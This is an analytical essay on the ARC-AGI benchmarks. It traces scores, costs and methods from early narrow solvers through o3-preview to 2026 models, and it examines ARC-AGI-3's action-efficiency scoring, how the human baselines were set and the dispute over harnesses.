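On ARC-AGI-1, blind search could reach 40% and a network trained for 67 cents could reach 44%. Neither can do anything except solve grid puzzles. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2026) treated the grids as pictures and trained an image-processing network on ARC data alone, then trained it further on each puzzle at test time. The network scored 60.4%, almost exactly what crowd workers had averaged on the public evaluation tasks in two attempts. The crowd workers could also read the instructions, operate an unfamiliar editor and describe their solutions in words. A system with no general ability can therefore score 40% or even 60% on ARC-AGI-1.

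Scores in this range can rank a narrow system above a more general one. In 2024, GPT-4o could write essays and computer programs, yet a brute-force search scored about eight times as high on ARC-AGI-1. It is less clear how high a score on ARC-AGI-2 must be before narrow methods can't easily explain it. Small networks and specialised training have reached about 35%, and the entries known to have gone far beyond that contain large language models. But 35% is only the best these methods have done so far, and the equivalent figure for ARC-AGI-1 rose from 20% to 60% in about five years.

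### Whether guided search is a form of abstraction

It is arguably wrong to contrast search with real reasoning, because people also solve ARC tasks by thinking of a rule, trying it on the demonstrations and dropping it if it fails. When Chollet released ARC, he suggested that a neural network could solve it by guiding a search over programs, so he did not regard search as cheating in itself. Case and Danger equate problem-solving with search in their title. On this view, abstraction means having the right concepts and knowing which to try first, so a system that guesses well is capable of abstraction.

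The quality of a solver's guesses can be measured in bits. Suppose the right program is one of 100 million. Picking it out takes about 27 bits of information, the equivalent of 27 yes-or-no questions. A blind search gets all 27 bits by trial and error. If one in a thousand of a language model's guesses is right, trial and error supplies only about 10 bits and the model supplies the other 17. A person who needs to consider only two or three rules supplies about 25. On this account, searching and understanding differ only in degree, though the difference is large.

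The objection seems right about guided search in general, but it helps some solvers more than others. Icecuber's program had good concepts only because icecuber wrote them. A language model learned its concepts from text and code that people wrote, which is closer to how a person learns them. The objection perhaps helps Pang's system most, because that system adds new functions to its library and reuses them on other puzzles, a simple case of forming an abstraction. But the ARC score doesn't depend on how many guesses a solver needed, so it can't distinguish a system that understood the puzzle from one that ran through a million programs. Critics later raised the same point against OpenAI's o3.

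## Language models on the static puzzles

At first, general-purpose language models did far worse on ARC than programs built for it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, GPT-4 scored close to 0%, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024. Chollet argued there that such a model stores millions of small procedures learned from human writing and responds to a prompt by retrieving one and applying it. This works for familiar requests, but an unfamiliar puzzle requires combining old procedures into a new one. Chollet concluded that these models had no fluid intelligence.

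Newer non-reasoning language models did little better. In June 2025, ARC Prize listed xAI's Grok 3 at 5.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 4.4%, about what GPT-4o had scored a year earlier. Grok 3 Mini, a smaller reasoning model, scored 16.5% at its lowest setting, for about one cent per task.

ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private tasks, giving them two attempts at each test input. The leading models' scores on the first version rose from 5% to 98.5% between 2024 and 2026. Their scores on the second version rose from about 3% to 95.8% between April 2025 and November 2026.

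### OpenAI's o3-preview

The largest single jump came in December 2024, when ARC Prize tested an unreleased OpenAI model now known as o3-preview. OpenAI asked for tests at two levels of computing power.

| Samples per task | Semi-private tasks | Cost per task | Time per task | Public evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 | 1.3 minutes | 82.8% |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes | 91.5% |

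A sample is one complete run of the model on a puzzle. ARC Prize also published the number of tokens, the small pieces of text a model writes, so one can work out where the extra computing went:

```
6 samples        33.5 million tokens / (100 tasks × 6)      ≈  56,000 per sample
1,024 samples    5.7 billion tokens / (100 tasks × 1,024)   ≈  56,000 per sample
```

So the model reasoned at the same length in both tests. The more expensive one simply ran it about 170 times as often.

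OpenAI did not explain how the system chose its answers from so many samples. The simplest method is to submit the two grids that come up most often. Suppose a model finds the right grid in 20% of its samples and its wrong grids are all different. With six samples, the right grid is submitted about 48% of the time. With 1,024 samples, it appears about 200 times and is practically certain to be submitted. But if two particular wrong grids come up in 30% and 25% of samples, the model will almost certainly fail with a large number of samples. Extra samples therefore help a model that produces the right grid more often than any particular wrong one, but not a model that consistently prefers an unintended rule.

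OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so its cost is an estimate based on the prices of other models, and ARC Prize has revised it twice. ARC Prize now estimates the cost of the 75.7% run at $26 per task, but some later comparisons list $200 because ARC Prize for a time used the price of a more expensive model. Both figures are higher than the roughly $5 per task that ARC Prize had paid people.

OpenAI had also trained the model on ARC tasks. In December, ARC Prize reported that the training used 75% of the public training set, which would be 300 tasks. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives the figure as 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, which could include public evaluation tasks. If it did, the 82.8% and 91.5% in the last column would be weak evidence that the model can solve new tasks. The semi-private scores would still come from tasks outside the training data, though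 training on similar tasks may have raised those scores. ARC Prize had no version without this training to test, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the training contributed.

Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and said that o3 could recombine what it had learned, which earlier language models could not do. He also said o3 was not general intelligence, because it still failed some very easy tasks. Even with 1,024 samples, it missed about 9% of the public evaluation tasks.

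### The released o3 and the second version

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse. ARC Prize measured 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at the low reasoning setting and 53% at the medium one. At medium, the model returned answers for only 93 of the 100 tasks, and the other seven counted as wrong.

The released version was a different model that accepted images, whereas o3-preview had worked only with text. OpenAI adapted it for use as a chatbot, gave it less computing power per answer, and said it had not trained the model directly on ARC. With so many changes, the fall from 75.7% to 53% can't be attributed to any one of them.

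On ARC-AGI-2, which had come out a month earlier, the released o3 scored 1.9% at its low setting, at a cost of $1.22 per task, and 2.9% at medium, at $2.52. Chollet had expected the new version to be hard for o3, but in December he had guessed only that it might score below 30%, even with a lot of computing.

At first, o3's highest setting produced no usable score because the model often timed out or failed to answer. It answered 37 of 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks and got 82% of those right, but the tasks it finished first tended to be the easy ones. If ARC Prize had counted the unanswered tasks as wrong, the score would have been about 30%. By June the highest setting worked, and o3 scored 6.5% on ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had the highest score of any model in the ARC Prize table, 8.6%, at $1.93 per task.

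### From 9% to 96% on ARC-AGI-2

Scores then rose faster on the second version than they had on the first. All the figures below are for semi-private tasks with two attempts, and a dash means that ARC Prize or the outlet reporting the score gave no cost.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 68% | $1 | 16% | $2 to $4 |
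| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 75% | $0.49 | 31% | $0.81 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 93.0% | $1.88 | 68.8% | – |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think (Google) | 96% | $7.17 | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 | 61.4% | $0.04 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 97.5% | – | 90.4% | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | – | 95.8% | – |

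The Grok 4 figures come from The Decoder, a technology news site. The Gemini 3 Pro score and cost on ARC-AGI-1 come from a forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). The February figures come from Vahdati and colleagues, and the Opus 5 figures come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

Several other models scored just below GPT-6.2 in ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists verified scores up to 20 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 94.2% on ARC-AGI-2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.8%. All these models score far above the average person, who solves about half of the semi-private tasks according to the outside estimate described earlier.

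Vahdati and colleagues observed in early 2026 that every kind of system did two to three times worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. They concluded that current methods had a fundamental limitation in combining rules. For the best general-purpose models, the difference has since nearly disappeared:

```
o3 (medium), April 2025       53.0 / 2.9    ≈  18
GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025    90.5 / 54.2   ≈  1.7
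GPT-6.2, November 2026        98.5 / 95.8   ≈  1.03
```

The gap was real, but it reflected how far the models had got by then. It didn't show where they would stop.

Not all new models score well, however. In October 2026, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 22.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2, and Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 74.0% and 23.5%. The public ARC tasks had been on the web for years, so the developers of these models could have used them too. Public ARC material may have helped the leading models, but access to it is not enough to produce a high score.

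### Why so many models stop at 98.5%

The highest ARC-AGI-1 score on ARC Prize's list is 98.5%, which ten models have reached. The first was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The other nine come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. A score of 98.5% on 100 tasks means losing the equivalent of one and a half tasks. If these models slipped at random at that average rate, each would have about a 56% chance of losing at most one task and so scoring at least 99%. The chance that all ten would score below 99% is about 0.03%, so they are almost certainly failing the same items.

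A model can earn half a point only on a task with two test inputs, by getting one of them right. All 19 scores above 94% on the list end in .5. The simplest explanation is that all of these models fail one part of the same two-part task and solve the other. The ten leaders would then also be failing one whole task, or the equivalent.

A model that solves half of a task has found a rule that works on one test grid and fails on the other. For example, if the mirror puzzle in the first section had one test grid of three columns and one of five, a solver that swapped only the outer columns would get half the credit. A task may be half solved because its demonstrations are ambiguous, the official answer to one part contains a mistake, or one test grid is much harder than the other.

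Outsiders can't tell why models miss the remaining tasks, because the tasks are secret and ARC Prize's list does not identify which ones are missed. An ambiguous task or a faulty answer key seems a more likely cause than difficulty, since the same models solve nearly all of the harder ARC-AGI-2 tasks. If so, 98.5% is effectively the maximum score, and ARC-AGI-1 can no longer distinguish between the best models.

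ARC-AGI-2 shows no such ceiling yet. A score of 95.8% leaves five of the 120 tasks unsolved, and the leading models' scores still span several percentage points.

### The fall in cost

ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that this model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at two cents per task. This is slightly better than o3-preview's best score from 19 months earlier, at about 1/228,000 of o3-preview's estimated cost. Paying a person $5 per task would cost 250 times as much as using the DeepSeek model.

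The comparison exaggerates technical progress, because o3-preview's 1,024 samples were a very expensive way to gain 12 points. In an earlier comparison, the cost per task fell 390-fold in a year, from about $4,500 for o3-preview to about $12 for GPT-5.2 Pro, and Vahdati and colleagues attribute much of that fall to running fewer samples in parallel. A fairer starting point is o3-preview's cheaper test, which cost $26 per task and scored 75.7%. DeepSeek's model beat that score by 13 points at 1/1,300 of the cost.

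Cost per task also depends on prices, which companies can change without changing the model. In April 2025, o3 at its medium setting cost $2.52 per ARC-AGI-2 task. In June, o3 at its highest setting, which generates more tokens, cost $0.83 because OpenAI had cut the price by 80%. Token counts would be a better measure of computation, although a large model uses more computation per token than a small one.

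Costs have fallen even among models that did not run 1,024 samples. On ARC-AGI-2, the released o3 scored 2.9% at $2.52 per task in April 2025, and DeepSeek's model scored 61.4% at four cents per task in July 2026. When o3-preview appeared, one could argue that its result came from brute force, but this is hard to argue about a model that costs a few cents per task.

### What changed in the models

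The best-documented change is that models now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Chollet and colleagues quote examples of models using these chains to check and correct their answers. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 writes that its current solution might not satisfy the puzzle's constraints, then tries other arrangements.

Developers teach models to reason this way mainly through reinforcement learning on checkable problems. It works roughly as follows.

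1. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations with a known result or code that has to pass tests.
2. The model writes many chains of reasoning for each problem, each ending in an answer.
3. The program marks each answer right or wrong.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that chains like the successful ones become more likely, and the cycle repeats.

This training does not require people to write out reasoning for the model to imitate. DeepSeek described the method in its January 2025 paper on the model R1. A variant, R1-Zero, started from a plain language model and learned to reason from this kind of reward alone. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71% during training. ARC Prize tested both models on ARC-AGI-1 that month, and R1 scored 15.8% and R1-Zero 14%.

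R1's results show that this training helps with ARC, but that the basic method alone was far from enough. R1 did about as well as Grok 3 Mini later would, and it scored only 1.3% on ARC-AGI-2. The method suits ARC because a program can check an output grid. Chollet and colleagues argue that reasoning models become reliable wherever the training data covers the subject well and answers can be checked automatically. Grid puzzles meet both conditions.

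The third change is more computation per answer. Its effect is easiest to see when the weights stay the same. DeepSeek V4 Flash has three effort settings:

| Effort | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 84.0% | 46.0% |
| High | 87.0% | 56.0% |
| Max | 89.0% | 61.4% |

More effort adds 15 points on the harder test and only 5 on the easier one. But even at low effort, the model scores many times higher than o3 did in 2025, so most of the improvement must come from training or the model's design. The benefit of more effort also varies by task, and on at least three of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, the model succeeded at high effort but failed at maximum effort.

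Outside software can add computation too. In late 2025, a company called Poetiq wrapped Gemini 3 Pro in a program that had the model propose a solution, examine feedback and revise it. The score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 31% to 54%, and the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31. Extra reasoning can be unnecessary. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 task with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Deep Think used 138,000 on the same task.

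Outsiders can mostly only guess how closed models work. In December 2024, Chollet speculated that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning, perhaps with a second model rating how promising they were, much as AlphaZero searches through moves in a board game. He also wrote that o3 relied on examples of reasoning that human experts had written or labelled. A month later, R1-Zero showed that a model can learn to reason without such examples, although this doesn't prove that OpenAI trained o3 without them.

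Models with published weights provide a check on such guesses. Anyone can download DeepSeek V4 Flash and see that it contains no hidden search program. Frieder's competition entry also ran on an openly available model, although with added software for testing programs and revising answers. So good results don't require a hidden search, whether or not o3-preview used one. But downloading a model's weights doesn't reveal whether its developers trained it on imitation ARC tasks, or on how many.

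### Reading a grid as a string of numbers

Some researchers thought that early models failed partly because they couldn't make out what the grids showed. Xu and colleagues tested this in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2023) by giving GPT-4 fifty of the simplest ARC tasks as text. It solved 13. It had trouble recognising objects whose cells were far apart in the text, such as shapes that extended over several rows.

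They then tried two ways of removing the difficulty. One was a new set of puzzles, 1D-ARC, in which every grid is a single row, so cells that are adjacent in the picture are also adjacent in the text. GPT-4 did better on these, but one-row puzzles are simpler in other ways too, so the improvement can't be attributed to the text format alone.

Another approach used a separate program to find the objects in each grid and give GPT-4 a list of their colours, sizes and positions instead of rows of digits. This nearly doubled the number of ARC tasks GPT-4 solved, so reading the grid was clearly part of the problem. It still failed to solve about half of the tasks, and these were among the easiest in the collection.

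ARC has no fixed definition of an object. In some tasks, touching cells of different colours form one object, and in others they are separate objects. Choosing the right division is often a large part of finding the rule, and in this experiment the separate program did some of that work for GPT-4. The improvement therefore reflects the combined effect of help with perception and help with abstraction.

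Vahdati and colleagues list identifying objects among the basic skills that ARC tests, and note that it is hard when a grid can plausibly be divided in several ways. On this view, one can't remove the effect of perception from an ARC score to get a measure of pure reasoning.

The image-processing network of Hu and colleagues, described earlier as a narrow solver, scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1 with no training in language, twelve times GPT-4o's score. This shows that a network designed for pictures can learn many ARC rules from much less data than a language model needs. But the network had also trained on ARC itself, so the comparison doesn't cleanly test whether GPT-4o scored lower because it lacked vision.

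*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, a paper from December 2025, separates the two steps more carefully, for models that accept images. A model first describes each picture in words without seeing the others, so it can't yet look for a rule. A model then tries to find the rule and apply it using only the descriptions. On three sets of puzzles similar to ARC, this worked considerably better than showing the model all the pictures at once. The researchers read the models' reasoning and traced about 80% of the failures to perception errors.

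These puzzles are smaller or simpler than ARC's, and the models worked from images, so we can't assume the 80% applies to GPT-4 reading digits. The result does show that giving a model pictures may replace one perceptual problem with another. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* found that simply showing models ARC grids as images made their results worse, because they applied rules less precisely. Images helped them find an overall pattern, and text helped them get each cell right. Combining the two improved on text alone, but by less than five percentage points.

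The strongest evidence that text was only a partial obstacle is that o3-preview scored 87.5% working from text alone. Long reasoning probably lets a model make up for what the text leaves out. In one of the reasoning chains that Chollet and colleagues quote, Claude Opus 4.5 decides to "verify the center point at row 9, column 15". A model that can work out coordinates can locate a vertical line without seeing it, just as a person can play chess from a written list of moves. This takes more work than seeing the line, and a plain language model that has to answer immediately can't write out the intermediate steps.

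### What a low score shows

To earn a point, a model has to read the grids correctly, find the rule, work out what it does to the test input and write every cell without a mistake. Failure at any of these steps gives the same score of zero. Suppose a model always finds the right rule but gets each cell wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others:

```
90 cells      0.99^90    ≈  40% of grids perfect
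400 cells     0.99^400   ≈   2% of grids perfect
```

If its errors were independent, a model that knew the rule for every ARC task but got about 3.3% of cells wrong would score only 5% on 90-cell grids in a single attempt. Real errors are not independent, and GPT-4o's mistakes were surely not all slips in applying a rule it knew.

Greenblatt's search through thousands of GPT-4o's programs, described earlier, is more direct evidence that the model's 5% score understated what it could do. The search solved 43% of the semi-private tasks. Much of that success depended on testing the programs and selecting among them, but selection can only find a correct rule if the model has written one. So for many tasks, GPT-4o could express the right rule but could not reliably identify it or apply it when it had to answer at once.

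Chollet could reply that this is what he meant. A person who needs thousands of guesses to solve a puzzle has not understood it, and having the parts of a solution is different from being able to combine them. He formally defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, and GPT-4o did badly by that standard. The low scores were good evidence that plain language models could not reliably work out unfamiliar rules and apply them in a single pass. This finding still held for Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick in 2025.

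These scores were much weaker evidence that language models have no abstract concepts, or that they could never learn to reason with them. A score alone can't support the first claim because it doesn't separate finding the rule from reading the grid and writing the answer. The second claim proved false within two years. Chollet was right that making GPT-4 larger would not have been enough, but the models that now solve nearly every static puzzle are still language models, trained differently and able to reason at greater length.

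## The interactive version, ARC-AGI-3

The static puzzles had two limits from the start. A solver could not test a guess before answering, and each answer earned either full credit or none. In the mirror puzzle from the first section, a solver unsure whether to mirror the grid or swap its outer columns cannot find out what happens on a wider grid.

ARC-AGI-3 comes close to the more interactive test Chollet suggested in 2019. It consists of 135 small games in which the player has to learn the rules by acting, and the score depends on how many actions that takes. After a trial version in 2025, ARC Prize described this measure, called action efficiency, as a way to track how well a player turns information from a game into a working strategy.

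### Playing without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell, although a game may offer only some of these actions. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. The prompt tells a language model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what winning involves.

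Each public game has six to ten levels. The first is a tutorial, easy enough for random play to win occasionally, and later levels combine the rules the player has already learned. The designers left out numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also gave the games meaningless names, such as ls20, because a descriptive name could reveal the goal.

*ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games test: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. An invented example is a game that shows a blue square, a red square, some grey lines and a yellow ring. The player explores by pressing keys and finds that the blue square moves. After a few more moves, the player may have a model in which grey lines block the blue square and the red square takes one step whenever the blue one does. The game doesn't state a goal, so the player must set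 one by guessing that the blue square should reach the yellow ring. Planning and execution then mean finding and following a route that avoids the red square, and changing the plan if the guess is wrong. A static task mainly tests modelling, because it supplies all the evidence and states the goal.

### The scoring formula

For each level that a model completes, ARC Prize compares the model's number of actions with a human baseline and squares the ratio:

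```
level score  =  (human actions / model's actions)²

Human baseline of 10 actions:

10 actions     (10/10)²    =  100%
20 actions     (10/20)²    =   25%
50 actions     (10/50)²    =    4%
100 actions    (10/100)²   =    1%
```

Without the square, a model that took twice as many actions as people would still get half the credit, which ARC Prize considered too generous. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between them. To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. In an official test, the run of 100 actions would therefore score zero.

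A model that beats the baseline can earn up to 115% on a level. (The printed formula applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the accompanying text gives 115%.) Later levels count for more, because each level's weight is its number. Here is an invented game with six levels, in which a model matches people on the first and third levels, takes twice as many actions on the second and never completes the fourth:

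```
game score  =  (1 × 1  +  2 × 0.25  +  3 × 1) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6)
            =  4.5 / 21
            ≈  21%
```

A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 6/21, or about 29%, here. The final score is the average over all games.

The scoring gives partial credit, but it combines how far a model gets with how efficiently it plays. A score of 29% could come from a model that finishes every level using nearly twice as many actions as people, or from one that matches people on the first three levels of every six-level game and then gets stuck.

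### Which people set the baseline

ARC Prize tested members of the public in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. Each participant received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. The technical report lists 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's account of the data lists 458 participants. About ten people tried each game, all seeing it for the first time. A game could stay in the test only if at least two of them completed every level.

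The baseline for each level is the upper-median number of actions among people who completed it. ARC Prize ranks them from fewest actions to most and takes the middle person's count, or the higher of the middle two counts if the number of people is even. With four or five finishers, the third sets the baseline.

This rule dates from April 2026, the month after the launch. The baseline was originally the second-best player's result. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the lowest number of actions out of reach, and with such a demanding baseline, that choice could dominate a player's score. ARC Prize therefore switched to the median. It also raised the limit on a level's score from 100% to 115%, so that one slow level would not spoil an otherwise excellent game. It said the two changes together shifted scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. That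 is plausible for models that were scoring almost nothing, but it seems low for people.

As with the static puzzles, the claim that "humans can solve 100%" means that some people solved each game. In ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games, players completed every level in 145 of 342 plays (42%). All ten players finished r11l, but only two of fourteen finished bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI stood to benefit from a low human score, but 48% is consistent with the completion rate.

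momom2, a forum commenter, calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the measure to produce a striking result. The criticism is fair about the 100%, which comes from the rule for selecting games and the definition of the baseline. But momom2 also says that the score is close to a yes-or-no measure of whether a model matches the best human, which goes too far. A model gets credit for each level it completes, and the current baseline is a middling finisher. Changing the baseline to the average tester's score would also not have closed the gap in March 2026, when the leading models scored about a hundredth of that.

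### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

A harness is the software around a model that controls what input it receives, what information is kept between steps and which tools it can use. ARC Prize now uses two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. The Standard harness carries forward any notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features from the model's developer to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories, so that the model can reuse earlier work.

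| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |

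The Standard harness figures for the last three models come from Faisal, though Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, gave 79% for Fable 5.2. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's list of results, which does not name the harness. The list's figures for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match their Provider Adapter scores, so the 97.7% is probably a Provider Adapter score too. Fable 5.2 leads on the Standard harness, but GPT-6.2 leads on the Provider Adapter.

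In March, Opus 4.6 had the highest score in the technical report. In a six-level game, completing the tutorial as efficiently as people is worth 1/21 of the score, or nearly 5%. A model that did this in about one game in ten and scored zero otherwise would therefore average 0.5%. The Decoder reported slightly different launch scores under the original baseline, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in first place at 0.37%. Differences this small are weak evidence of which model was better.

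Simpler programs had already done better in the trial version. The winner of an August 2025 competition was a small network that learned which actions were likely to change the screen, and so wasted fewer moves than random play. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The language models faced different games in March, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but narrow search programs also had an early lead on the static puzzles.

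Progress was slow at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, and its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports a record of 1.5%. Opus 5 then reached 30.2% in July, even though ARC Prize had time to test it only at its second-highest reasoning setting.

The size of that jump raised suspicions that Anthropic had trained the model on similar games. According to The Decoder, Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games, and found a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same kind, but acknowledges that Witness can't show what data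 Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. Two games are not much evidence either way, but the model must have relied on prior knowledge in the first one, because it stated the rules before it had seen what any of its actions did.

### Playing more efficiently than people

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to surpass the human baseline on most levels. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0% of levels and, according to ARC Prize, an average of 51.7% fewer per level. With a margin this wide, Astra would probably have beaten many of the second-best players too, so the change of baseline does not explain the result.

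That run scored 98.6% overall. A model can lose on a few levels and still score close to 100% because it earns extra credit elsewhere. In a six-level game, a model with the maximum 115% on the first five levels can use about a quarter more actions than people on the last one and still get full marks:

```
(15 × 1.15  +  6 × 0.625) / 21  =  100%

last level:  score 0.625  =  (1 / 1.26)²
```

ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after models could finish the games. It now describes a more binary pattern, in which a leading model that understands how a game works generally plays about as efficiently as people. The main difficulty for such models seems to be understanding the game, and the number of actions they take adds less information than the designers had hoped. The action count still distinguishes these models from programs that search by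 trial and error.

People remain much cheaper. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Action efficiency doesn't reflect this difference because it measures only the number of moves, not the computation between them.

### The dispute over the harness

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two models had used different harnesses, and that the like-for-like scores were 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. This is still an eightfold increase in two months.

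The argument had started in July, when OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. One grid contains 4,096 cells, so the history could hold about 40 grids at most. People needed about 50 actions for one level of the public game vc33, so the harness could drop the start of such a level before the model finished it.

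OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the private reasoning from earlier turns, and compaction summarises old history instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the comparison is unsound because OpenAI's figure is for the public games and Opus 5's is for the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games with the official harness.

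Chollet responded that a fair setup cannot use software that was made for the benchmark or that contains knowledge of its format. It can use a company's general-purpose settings if the company did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to all its customers. He acknowledged a "potential parity issue", because each company's settings differ, but accepted it as long as testers report the settings and the cost. Since September, ARC Prize has reported both harnesses.

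The rule excludes some very high scores. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness called Schema that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and plan with it. Using Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with unchanged weights, Schema scored 98.98% on the public games. It used the stronger model to replay any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which raises the score somewhat. But Opus 4.8 had scored only 1.5% in ARC Prize's test, so most of the difference must come from Fable 5, the easier conditions and Schema's help.

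Competition entries can openly use purpose-built software. In Frieder's system, a model uses short runs of actions to test its guesses about a game. It records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files it can consult later. Running on a single graphics chip, the system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder did not train it on the test games.

### Reasoning or note-taking

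ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it gives a player everything needed to solve each game and treats all models alike. The model has to decide what to write down, which ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to do. Deciding what will matter later is arguably part of understanding a game, and is also useful in long jobs that exceed a model's memory.

The scores for GPT-6 Astra at each level of reasoning suggest that note-taking was nevertheless the main thing holding the model back:

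| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning switched off, compared with 62.7% with the Standard harness at maximum reasoning effort. So it could work out nearly all the games, and the Standard score greatly understates this ability. More reasoning helped mainly where the model had to reconstruct its understanding from notes.

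On the Standard harness, Astra did worse at the low reasoning setting than with no reasoning at all. ARC Prize does not explain this result. With private reasoning switched off, Astra may have reasoned more in its visible replies, which the harness carries forward. At the low setting, more of its reasoning may have been private and then lost. The wording of the prompt could also matter. ARC Prize had earlier changed it to invite models explicitly to include notes with their actions, which suggests that some models had not been doing so.

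The human testers had no notepad, but they could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. The Provider Adapter is closer to human play in this respect, so it seems fairer for comparing models with people. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing models with one another, as long as one treats the score as measuring both reasoning and note-taking. A high score on it is impressive, but a low score could reflect poor reasoning or just poor notes.

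### The notes Astra wrote

ARC Prize found that Astra's notes were more precise and compact than those of other models. Astra invented a shorthand for each game. These fragments come from two games, s5i5 and wa30:

```
L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…

extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1

9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)

Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west
```

The first fragment records the level, the rotation of a central hub and the length of a mechanism that Astra identified by its colour number. The second is a step-by-step plan for lengthening or shortening particular mechanisms. The third lists where to click to shorten one mechanism, turn the hub or lengthen another. The fourth, from wa30, records the player's position and that the player is carrying nothing and facing west.

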